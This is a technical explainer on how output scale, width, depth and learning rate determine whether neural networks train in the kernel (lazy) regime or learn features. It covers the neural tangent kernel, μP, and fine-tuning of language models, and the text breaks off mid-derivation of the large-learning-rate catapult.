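# Feature learning and the kernel regime: how learning rate and training length decide whether a network learns signal or fits noise

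## What separates the kernel regime from feature learning, and what counts as noise?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for "cat" against "dog". The intermediate values are the network's features, its internal description of the input. Before training, the weights and therefore the features are random.

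Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples, and this can happen in two ways. In the kernel regime, which many papers call "lazy" training, the features stay almost exactly as they were at the random start, and training finds a good way of combining them. In the feature-learning or "rich" regime, the features themselves change to suit the task. Both can bring the error on the training examples down to zero, but the resulting networks can differ in how well they handle new examples (generalisation) and in what they do with training examples that carry a wrong label. Which regime a training run ends up in depends on the scale of the output, the size of each training step and the number of steps.

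### Gradient descent and effective training time

A loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how far the outputs are from the labels, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Its gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets their size. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines an epoch as one full pass through the dataset. Training often runs for many epochs.

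When the steps are small, the result of training depends almost entirely on the product $\eta t$. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 end close to where a thousand steps at 0.001 end, because $\eta t = 1$ in both cases. This product is the effective training time, written $\tau$ below; *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) calls it "effective optimization time". As the step size approaches zero, the weights follow a smooth curve, the gradient flow $d\theta/d\tau = -\nabla\mathcal{L}$. Much of the theory concerns gradient flow because the learning rate drops out of it, but gradient flow cannot describe any effect of a large step beyond covering more time.

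### The network as a linear model around its starting point

Over a short enough distance any smooth function looks like a straight line. Applied to a network $f(x;\theta)$ with initial weights $\theta_0$, this gives the first-order expansion

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is the linearised network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it is linear in the weights but still highly nonlinear in the input $x$. The vector $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ has one entry per weight, which measures how much the output on $x$ would change if that weight moved slightly. These entries are also features of $x$, and random initialisation fixes them before training begins. Fitting the linearised network is therefore ordinary linear regression on a very long list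 of fixed features.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced, compares two inputs through these vectors:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$$

Its role becomes clear from a single training step. Let $\ell_i'$ be the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output there. With $n$ examples, gradient descent moves the weights by $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \ell_i'\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$. Multiplying by the gradient at some other input $x$ gives the change in the output at $x$:

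$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\ell_i'$$

$\Theta(x,x_i)$ is the rate at which correcting an error on training example $x_i$ shifts the network's output on $x$. If two photographs have a large kernel value, the network's outputs on them move together.

If the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training, only the current errors on the right-hand side change, so the initial kernel and the labels determine the whole course of training. Inner products determine a set of vectors up to a common rotation (or reflection), so under a constant kernel the gradient features can at most rotate together, which doesn't affect any prediction. In this sense, a constant kernel means fixed features. When the kernel changes, training changes which inputs the network treats as similar.

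Jacot and colleagues gave an exact solution for the constant-kernel case with squared error. The initial error on the training set splits into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix (divided by $n$), and the component with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the effective training time. A pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore needs a hundred times the effective training time. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason for early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the slow patterns.

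Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely many units per layer, given a particular scaling of the weights. In that limit, each hidden unit's activity changes by a vanishing amount, but the many tiny changes add up to a substantial change in the output. For a while, then, the kernel regime looked like a property of very wide networks.

### Output scale

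Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that width was incidental. Essentially any smooth model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and carries a large enough multiplier. To see why, train the rescaled function

$$F(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\big[f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)\big]$$

Subtracting a frozen copy of the initial network makes the output start at exactly zero. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) calls the constant $\gamma$ the feature-learning strength. A small $\gamma$ means a large multiplier.

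If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, fitting them requires $F$ to change by about 1 but $f$ by only about $\gamma$. The initial gradient of $f$ does not depend on $\gamma$, so moving the weights a distance of order $\gamma$ is enough. The gradient barely changes over such a short distance, so the network can fit the data with almost no change in its features.

Atanasov and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model, $F(w) = (w^L-1)/\gamma$, which is a simplified version of a network with $L$ layers. Training starts from $w=1$. With $L=2$ and a target output of 1, it fits the target exactly at $w=\sqrt{1+\gamma}$, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The weight goes from 1 to about 1.005 when $\gamma=0.01$, and to about 10.05 when $\gamma=100$. The kernel of this model is the squared slope, $4w^2/\gamma^2$, so over training it grows by a factor of exactly $1+\gamma$, which is 1.01 in the first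 case and 101 in the second.

Chizat and colleagues put the same reasoning in general form by asking whether one step changes the loss by a larger fraction than it changes the model's derivative. For squared error, with $h$ the model's vector of outputs and $y^*$ the targets, lazy training follows when

$$\kappa = \|h(\theta_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

Here $Dh$ is the slope with respect to the weights and $D^2h$ the curvature. Multiplying the model by $1/\gamma$ raises the curvature by $1/\gamma$ and the squared slope by $1/\gamma^2$, so $\kappa$ falls in proportion to $\gamma$. This works only if the initial output stays bounded, hence the subtraction above. They then proved that, over any fixed stretch of gradient flow, the weights move a distance of order $\gamma$, stay within order $\gamma^2$ of the weights of the linearised model, and give outputs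 within order $\gamma$ of its outputs. (The theorem rescales the loss to keep the speed of fitting steady; in practice the learning rate has to shrink along with $\gamma$.)

The multiplier can be implicit in the size of the initial weights. In a network with $q$ layers, no bias terms, and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling all the initial weights multiplies the output by $2^q$. Larger initial weights therefore also push the network towards the kernel regime, provided the initial output does not grow with them.

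Simon and colleagues reran an experiment by Chizat in which the features are easy to see. They trained a student network with 200 hidden units to match a teacher network with three. The inputs are two-dimensional, so each hidden unit's weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At $\gamma=10$, the student's arrows grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. At $\gamma\approx0.03$, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

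The papers use different notation, and the scales sometimes run in opposite directions. Chizat and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the multiplier, so large $\alpha$ means the kernel regime, whereas in Atanasov's convention large $\gamma$ means feature learning. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) renames Chizat's $\alpha$ to $\beta$ and then works with its inverse. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* uses $\zeta$ for richness, and $c$ is another symbol for output scale. The conversion between symbols can also depend on width. In the parameterisation behind the NTK, Atanasov and colleagues give $\alpha = 1/(\gamma\sqrt{N})$ for a network of width $N$, so the same $\alpha$ means different feature-learning strengths in narrow and wide networks. All results below are in terms of $\gamma$, with small $\gamma$ meaning the kernel regime.

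### Ordinary and linearised networks on photographs

Chizat and colleagues also asked whether the kernel regime could explain deep learning's practical success. They trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As they lowered $\gamma$ from its standard value of 1 in factors of ten, VGG-11's accuracy dropped markedly and then levelled off, as expected if the network was approaching its linearised form. They then widened both networks to favour linearisation and compared $\gamma=1$ with $\gamma=10^{-7}$.

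| Network (widened) | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18 | linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gaps in test accuracy are 28 and 34 points. Two older methods that also learn no features had reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same task, so the linearised networks were poor even for linear models. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain why deep networks work.

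The training column complicates that reading. The linearised networks had far more weights than examples and should have been able to fit every label, yet they classified only 55 to 61% of the training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues traced this to the spectrum of the tangent kernel. In VGG-11, the largest 0.2% of the eigenvalues were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell off roughly as one over their rank. By the $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ rule, most patterns in the labels would have needed much longer training. The table therefore combines the accuracy lost because features are fixed with the accuracy lost because gradient descent is too slow to use some of them. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised convolutional network, designed to avoid the problem, that reached 77.4%, still 12 points below the ordinary VGG-11. However, the architectures differ, and the 77.4% came without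 data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

These numbers are now out of date, and they never held as a general rule. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) found that fully connected networks mostly did better in the kernel regime, while a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did better with feature learning. Near-linear training also occurs in practice. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) happens close to the linearised regime.

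### Measuring the regime

The most obvious measure is the relative weight change, $\|\theta-\theta_0\|/\|\theta_0\|$. It is easy to compute, and Atanasov and colleagues confirmed that weights move farther at larger $\gamma$ under every norm they used. But it can mislead in wide networks, where a change that is small relative to the whole weight vector may still alter the features if it lies in a few directions that matter. For ReLU networks, in which each unit is either on or off for a given input, Chizat and colleagues measured the share of units that were in the same state after training as before. In their linearised networks it was 100%.

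The change in the kernel is a measure closer to the definition. Geiger and colleagues computed $\|\Theta_{\text{end}}-\Theta_{\text{start}}\|/\|\Theta_{\text{start}}\|$ on test inputs. In the kernel regime this ratio grew in proportion to $\gamma$, as in the one-weight model. The crossover to feature learning came where the change was about as large as the initial kernel, and past that point the ratio grew roughly as $\gamma^{1.3}$. They also froze the kernel from the end of training and used it for plain kernel learning from scratch. The test error was essentially the same as the trained network's, which suggests that the final kernel holds most of what feature learning achieved.

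The boundary between the regimes is partly a matter of convention. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) counts training as linear only if the kernel's rate of change is exactly zero, and the one-weight model doesn't meet that standard even at $\gamma=0.01$. For finite networks, it makes more sense to treat the regimes as two ends of a scale.

A large change in the kernel could be a change in a useless direction. Kernel–label alignment addresses this by asking whether the kernel groups inputs the way the labels do. For a kernel matrix $K$ on $P$ examples with labels $y$, Atanasov and colleagues define it as

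$$\mathrm{KTA}(K,y) = \frac{y^\top K y}{\|K\|\,\|y\|^2}$$

Suppose the labels are $\pm1$ and $\|K\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A kernel that is $+1$ for every pair in the same class and $-1$ for every pair in different classes scores 1. A kernel that assigns zero similarity to every pair of distinct examples scores $1/\sqrt{P}$, or 0.1 for a hundred examples. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) applies a measure of this type to the network's last layer and reports that it rises as a network passes from lazy to rich training during grokking. In grokking, a network performs well on new data only long after it has fitted its training set.

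Atanasov and colleagues saw alignment grow at large $\gamma$ while the loss was still flat, but the effect depended on the norm. The rise was clearest with the nuclear norm (the sum of singular values), whereas with the Frobenius norm alignment sometimes dipped before the loss fell. High alignment at the end of training is also little evidence of feature learning by itself, since the random initial kernel may happen to suit the task, so it has to be compared with the initial value.

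None of these quantities measures how well a network performs. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits whose images also encode the label, where richer training dynamics did not lead to better generalisation. It proposes scoring the richness of the dynamics without reference to performance. Simon and colleagues write that the definition of feature learning is much debated, but that there is agreement on a minimum requirement: the hidden activations on a given input must change from their initial values.

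### Three meanings of noise

The word "noise" has at least three uses in this literature, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Label noise means training labels that are wrong or random and stay the same throughout training. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) uses a typical dataset, with 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 more labelled by coin toss. A coin toss is right half the time, so 20% of the labels are random but only about 10% are wrong. Papers quote both kinds of percentage, so it helps to check which one is meant. A network interpolates the data when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

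Input noise is the part of each input that has nothing to do with its label, such as the grain of a photograph or the arrangement of leaves behind an animal. The signal is the part that predicts the true label on new data. Input noise is present even when every label is correct, but a network can also use it to memorise wrong labels. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the general features of cats won't help the network fit that label, but the exact pattern of leaves in that picture will.

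SGD noise comes from the training procedure rather than the data. A random batch gives only an estimate of the full gradient, and the error in that estimate changes from step to step, whereas a wrong label pushes the network toward the same wrong answer every time its example is used. For small batches, the strength of SGD noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $T=\eta/B$, often called the SGD temperature. Atanasov and colleagues trained networks on fresh data at every step and found that batch size barely affected the average loss curve. They cite earlier work in which SGD noise sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when training repeated a fixed dataset.

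Doubling the learning rate $\eta$ while keeping the batch size and number of steps fixed doubles both the temperature and the effective training time, and also makes each step larger. If the network then generalises differently, any of these three changes could be the reason.

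## How do output scale, width and learning rate together set the regime?

Widening a network can have the same effect as raising its output multiplier, because both reduce how far each hidden unit has to move to change the output. Both also change which learning rates work. If two networks differ in width or output scale but share a learning rate, their results may differ only because that rate works badly for one of them.

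### Why very wide networks become kernel methods

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and a single number $x$ as input:

$$f(x) = m\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\phi(u_i x)$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, $m$ is a fixed multiplier, and the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start as independent random numbers of about size 1. The terms have random signs, so their sum is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size. Setting $m=1/\sqrt n$ therefore keeps the initial output at about size 1 at any width. This choice is called NTK scaling, and the constant-kernel result of Jacot and colleagues uses it.

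Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, follow one gradient step through such a network. The gradient for $u_i$ contains the factor $m$, so at a learning rate of about 1 each hidden unit's activity changes by about $1/\sqrt n$. These $n$ changes all push the output in the same direction, and each reaches it through another factor of $m$, so together they shift the output by about $n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=1$. At a width of 10,000, the output can change by 1 while each unit's activity changes by only about 1%, and as the width goes to infinity the features stop changing.

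Mean-field scaling sets $m=1/n$ and multiplies the learning rate by $n$. The gradient for $u_i$ is about $1/n$, so the larger learning rate makes $u_i$ move by about 1. At any width, each unit's activity changes by an amount comparable to its own size, and the output again shifts by about 1. The initial output is now about $1/\sqrt n$, so it approaches zero as the network gets wider.

Mean-field and NTK scaling differ only in how the feature-learning strength $\gamma$ depends on the width $n$. Mean-field scaling holds $\gamma$ fixed, whereas NTK scaling amounts to $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$. A network of width 10,000 under NTK scaling therefore trains at $\gamma=0.01$.

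Standard scaling, the default in PyTorch, has no multipliers and starts most weights at about $1/\sqrt n$. The gradient for each output weight is the activity of a hidden unit, so one step changes the output by the learning rate times the sum of $n$ squared activities, or about $\eta n$. To keep this change from growing with width, $\eta$ has to shrink as $1/n$. At that rate, in a network with several hidden layers, the last one moves by only about $1/\sqrt n$, as under NTK scaling. Yang and Hu tested the stability limit on CIFAR-10 with networks of two hidden layers and found that the largest workable rate did fall as $1/n$.

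Their remedy was the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. It starts the output weights at about $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ and gives the first and last layers multipliers, so that one learning rate changes the activities in every layer by an amount of order 1. With a single hidden layer, μP is equivalent to mean-field scaling. In the CIFAR-10 test, the largest learning rate that worked under μP was the same at every width.

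### Only two kinds of infinite-width limit

Yang and Hu then considered every scheme that scales the multipliers, initial weights and learning rate as powers of the width $n$. In each scheme, training changes the activities of the last hidden layer by about $n^{-r}$, where $r$ depends on the scheme. They discarded unstable schemes, where $r$ is negative and the activities blow up, and trivial ones, where the output never changes. They proved that in all the remaining schemes, the network learns features if $r=0$ and is in the kernel regime if $r>0$. In the kernel regime, a fixed kernel determines how each gradient step changes the network's output. NTK scaling and standard scaling both have $r=1/2$, while μP has $r=0$.

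Yang and Hu define the kernel regime by how the output changes during training and feature learning by how the hidden activations change, so the division between them is not true by definition. They give as an exception a linear network in which only the first layer trains, which learns features while staying in the kernel regime. The proof assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU nonlinearity, SGD, and a number of steps that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, with a nonlinear "operator regime" in place of the kernel regime.

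Pretraining is therefore useless in a kernel limit, since it leaves the random initial features unchanged. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the NTK limit but separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit. Finite-width networks came closer to the feature-learning result as they got wider.

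The theorem describes infinite-width limits, but a standard network of ordinary width does learn features. There is also some dispute about what counts as a feature. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that, under a suitable definition, the features of infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime still evolve during training and capture correlations in the data. These features differ from the hidden activities that Yang and Hu measure, so the two results are compatible.

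### The map of γ against learning rate

Under μP, width no longer affects the regime, which leaves $\gamma$ and $\eta$. Atanasov and colleagues varied these two together, taking $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$ at two values per factor of ten. For each $\gamma$, they started with a learning rate of at least $10^{10}$, lowered it until training converged, then tried a range of smaller rates. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers with plain SGD. The data were a million synthetic handwritten digits, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with about six million images, and TinyImageNet with heavy augmentation. The large datasets allowed training on fresh examples at every step, which rules out memorisation of repeated examples.

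For each $\gamma$, only a band of learning rates trained the network. Below it the loss barely moved in the steps available, and above it training diverged. With $T$ steps and $L$ layers of weights, the edges of the band scaled as follows:

| Regime | Lowest usable rate | Highest usable rate, squared error | Highest usable rate, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ($\gamma\ll1$) | $\gamma^2/T$ | $\gamma^2$ | $\gamma$ |
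| Strong feature learning ($\gamma\gg1$) | $\gamma/T$ | $\gamma^{2/L}$ | $\gamma^{2/L}$ |

The best rate scaled as $\gamma^2$ for small $\gamma$ and as $\gamma^{2/L}$ for large $\gamma$. (With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, rates between $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma$ produced "catapults", in which the loss shoots up before it falls.)

The one-weight model $F(w)=(w^L-1)/\gamma$ is enough to derive the squared-error scalings. With a target of 1, the solution is $w_*=(1+\gamma)^{1/L}$, and the curvature of the loss there is

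$$\lambda = \frac{L^2}{\gamma^2}\,(1+\gamma)^{2-2/L}$$

Near a minimum, each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the distance shrinks only if $\eta<2/\lambda$. For small $\gamma$, the bracket is close to 1, so the highest usable rate is about $2\gamma^2/L^2$. For large $\gamma$, the bracket is close to $\gamma^{2-2/L}$, which cancels most of the $\gamma^2$, so the highest usable rate is about $2\gamma^{2/L}/L^2$.

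Suppose a network in the kernel regime trains well at $\gamma=0.01$ with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Cutting $\gamma$ tenfold, to 0.001, requires cutting the learning rate 100-fold, to $10^{-6}$. The output multiplier is ten times larger, so the gradient is ten times larger, and a given change in the weights moves the output ten times as far. Without a lower learning rate, each step would therefore change the output 100 times as much. Lowering the rate to $10^{-6}$ makes each step move the weights a tenth as far as before and change the output by the same amount. The weight updates become so small that Atanasov and colleagues needed double-precision arithmetic below $\gamma=10^{-3}$. They found that a $\gamma$ of $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-3}$ was already low enough to reach the kernel limit in practice.

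For large $\gamma$, depth matters because the curvature grows during training. In the two-layer version of the model at $\gamma=100$, the kernel grows 101-fold, and at the solution the curvature equals the kernel, so a learning rate set just below the limit for the initial kernel would end up about 100 times too high. Extra layers lower the limit further. Raising $\gamma$ tenfold allows a tenfold higher rate with two layers but only about a threefold higher one with four. Atanasov and colleagues measured the sharpness of trained fully connected and convolutional networks and found that it scaled as predicted, as $\gamma^{-2}$ at small $\gamma$ and $\gamma^{-2/L}$ at large $\gamma$.

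The lower edge of the band depends on the number of training steps through the effective training time $\eta t$. In the kernel regime, the model's error shrinks as $e^{-L^2\eta t/\gamma^2}$. For the error to fall substantially within $T$ steps, $\eta T$ has to reach about $\gamma^2/L^2$, so training for ten times as many steps lowers the minimum usable rate tenfold. With $L=2$, $\gamma=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the usable band runs from about $2.5\times10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$.

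At large $\gamma$ the weight itself has to grow. It initially moves $\eta L/\gamma$ per step, so it changes by about 1 only if $\eta T$ reaches about $\gamma$. With two layers, both edges of the band then rise in proportion to $\gamma$ (apart from a logarithm), so any $\gamma$ remains trainable. With more layers, the lower edge rises faster than the upper one until they meet, so the number of steps limits how large $\gamma$ can be. For four layers, this limit is of order $T^2$. In the experiments, the trainable region shrank as layers were added.

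Very deep ResNets under plain μP departed from these curves at large $\gamma$ and followed a different scaling. The usual pattern returned only after Atanasov and colleagues reduced the contribution of each block of layers according to depth. Small batches lowered the highest usable learning rate at large $\gamma$.

### Large γ on fresh data

With the learning rate rescaled for each $\gamma$, final test accuracy rose with $\gamma$ and then levelled off. Given enough steps, networks with large $\gamma$ usually matched or beat those at the ordinary setting of $\gamma=1$. Their loss stayed on a long plateau before dropping suddenly, sometimes in several stages, so large $\gamma$ looked harmful if training ended during the plateau. By the end of longer runs, networks with different large values of $\gamma$ gave nearly the same outputs on test images, while networks in the kernel regime gave clearly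 different ones.

Raising $\gamma$ beyond a moderate value brought only small gains, and Atanasov and colleagues consider very large values impractical because of the extra training time. The result applies only to fresh data. In earlier experiments on repeated data, strong feature learning made performance worse.

### A network that can be solved exactly

The one-weight model has no width and no random start. Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solved a model with both: a linear network with one hidden layer of any width $d$, trained by gradient flow on inputs that lie along a single line. Let $g$ be the output multiplier. For inputs of size 1, a target $y$, the same learning rate in both layers and a large number of hidden units with random weights of variance 1, their formula for the speed of learning reduces to

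$$\frac{1}{t_c^2} = \eta^2g^2y^2 + \eta^2g^4d^2$$

where $t_c$ is roughly the time that learning takes. The first term depends on the target, and Xu and Ziyin identify it with feature learning. The second depends only on the inputs and the initial weights, and it is the kernel's contribution. The kernel term is $g^2d^2/y^2$ times the feature term. Under NTK scaling, $g=1/\sqrt d$ and this ratio is $d/y^2$, so the kernel term takes over as the network widens. Under mean-field scaling, $g=1/d$ and the ratio is $1/y^2$ at every width.

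The formula also agrees with the map of Atanasov and colleagues. Their convention corresponds to $g=1/(\gamma d)$ with a learning rate proportional to $d$. For $y=1$, the ratio of the two terms is $1/\gamma^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.01$ and 1/10,000 at $\gamma=100$. The learning time scales as $\gamma^2/\eta$ when $\gamma$ is small and as $\gamma/\eta$ when it is large, which gives the two lower edges $\gamma^2/T$ and $\gamma/T$. The model cannot predict the upper edges because gradient flow has no step size.

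To draw a full phase diagram, Xu and Ziyin let every setting grow or shrink as a power of one scaling parameter. The network is in the kernel regime if the kernel term strictly dominates and the two layers start out neither aligned nor opposed. Otherwise it learns features. With width as the scaling parameter, common schemes come out as follows:

| Scheme | Output multiplier | Initial variance, first layer | Initial variance, second layer | Learning rate | Regime |
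|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | $1/\sqrt d$ | 1 | 1 | constant | kernel |
| Mean-field | $1/d$ | 1 | 1 | $\propto d$ | feature learning |
| Xavier | 1 | $1/d$ | $1/d$ | constant | feature learning |
| Kaiming | 1 | 1 | $1/d$ | $\propto 1/d$ | kernel |
| Kaiming, rescaled | $1/d$ | 1 | $1/d$ | $\propto d$ | feature learning |

Xavier and Kaiming are two popular methods for setting initial weights. The last two rows start from the same weights but end up in different regimes, so the initialisation alone does not determine the regime. Xu and Ziyin show how to choose a multiplier and learning rate that produce feature learning for any initialisation.

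They tested the diagram on CIFAR-10 with two-layer ReLU networks, which the theory does not strictly cover. Moving the Kaiming network into the feature-learning regime raised test accuracy by about 5%, and moving the Xavier network into the kernel regime lowered it by about 10%. In three kernel-regime schemes, the relative weight change fell with width as $d^{-0.47}$, $d^{-1.08}$ and $d^{-1.93}$, where the theory predicted $d^{-0.5}$, $d^{-1}$ and $d^{-2}$.

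The exact solution also shows that this model learns features by turning the weights of its two layers towards each other, turning them away from each other or changing their size. In the kernel regime, all three effects vanish and the two layers' weights stay almost perpendicular. The solution covers only a linear network trained on one-dimensional data without SGD noise.

### Depth in transformer pretraining

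Transformers, the networks behind large language models, add depth as a further scale. Each block of layers adds its result to a running representation $h$:

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + L^{-a}\,\mathcal F_\ell(h^\ell)$$

where $L$ now counts blocks and the exponent $a$ sets how much each block contributes as the network deepens. μP fixes the scaling with width but leaves $a$ open. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared $a=0.5$ with $a=1$, and named the second choice CompleteP.

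A layer is called lazy with respect to some of its weights if, as width and depth grow, the effect of updating those weights approaches what the linearised layer would give. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights in turn. To keep the total change in $h$ stable, each weight may move by about $L^{a-1}$ per step. The linear part of the block's change is then $L^{-a}\times L^{a-1}=L^{-1}$, and the part from both weights changing together is $L^{-a}\times L^{2(a-1)}=L^{a-2}$. The ratio of the second part to the first is $L^{a-1}$. At $a=0.5$ and 100 blocks, this ratio is a tenth, and it keeps falling as blocks are added. At $a=1$ it does not depend on depth. This laziness is narrower than the kernel regime, since at $a=0.5$ the representation as a whole still changes.

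In language models with 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate constant as depth changed. Dey and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter. At the largest size, CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation for the best-shaped model and 34.4% less for a 179-layer model. The choice $a=0.5$ did worse than μP in both cases.

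These savings do not isolate the effect of laziness. Dey and colleagues attribute the gap at large depth to learning rates that no longer suited the deeper μP models, and the comparison does not separate this effect from the loss of nonlinearity within blocks. They also fitted their scaling curves to only three model sizes.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning favours the kernel regime because it starts from weights that already work. In the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, $\kappa$ is proportional to the initial error, so a model that nearly solves the task before fine-tuning has a small $\kappa$. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proves that fine-tuning approaches kernel behaviour as width grows if wider pretrained models solve the task ever more accurately without further training.

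How closely a pretrained language model's fixed kernel can match fine-tuning depends on the prompt. To classify a film review, one can add "It was ___" and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible", which resembles its pretraining task. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. With a suitable prompt, regression on the pretrained model's fixed kernel came close to fine-tuning on most tasks. On one set of film reviews, kernel regression scored 88.3% and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. On a question-sorting task whose prompt was only a colon, kernel regression scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%.

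Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met the criteria for kernel behaviour, but these criteria were loose. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change on average by up to twice their size.

Later work on larger models supports a weaker claim, that the kernel may change in scale but otherwise stays nearly the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernel of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. The kernel changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. A kernel that only grows or shrinks overall has the same effect as a change in learning rate, so the initial kernel can still predict which examples reinforce each other. However, cosine similarity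 does not measure such changes in scale. Even at a similarity of 0.99, the bound that Wang and colleagues prove allows a deviation of about 14% of the initial kernel's size.

Penalising weight movement can also push fine-tuning towards the kernel regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Their bound on how far the weights can move then grows as $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, which levels off, instead of growing in proportion to training time $t$. Their bound on the gap between the outputs of the real and linearised models still grows with time, and too strong a penalty hurts performance.

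The learning rate can also decide the regime in fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues found that the fixed kernel could solve AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, yet fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. They suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough to solve the task, but that they selected a larger rate, with more complex dynamics, because they were searching for the most accurate run.

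## Can a higher learning rate alone take a network out of the kernel regime?

Gradient descent on a linearised network with squared error is stable only up to a learning rate of $2/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the start of training. Above this critical rate, the error along the top eigenvector flips sign and grows at every step. Since $\lambda_0$ scales as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the feature-learning strength, the critical rate scales as $\gamma^2$. Many real networks train at rates well above the critical rate, and the linearised network cannot describe them well at those rates.

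### The catapult in a one-example network

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out what happens above the critical rate in a network simple enough to solve. It has $n$ hidden units, no nonlinear function, NTK scaling, and a single training example with input 1 and label 0. If the vectors $u$ and $v$ hold the weights of the two layers, the output on that example is $f = u\cdot v/\sqrt n$ and the loss is $f^2/2$. One gradient step gives

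$$u' = u - \frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,v, \qquad v' = v - \frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,u$$

With one example, the kernel is a single number, $\lambda = (\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/n$, which starts near 2 if the weights have variance 1. Multiplying out $u'\cdot v'$ and $\|u'\|^2+\|v'\|^2$ gives the new output and the new kernel:

$$f' = \Big(1-\eta\lambda+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{n}\Big)f, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda+\frac{\eta f^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda-4)$$

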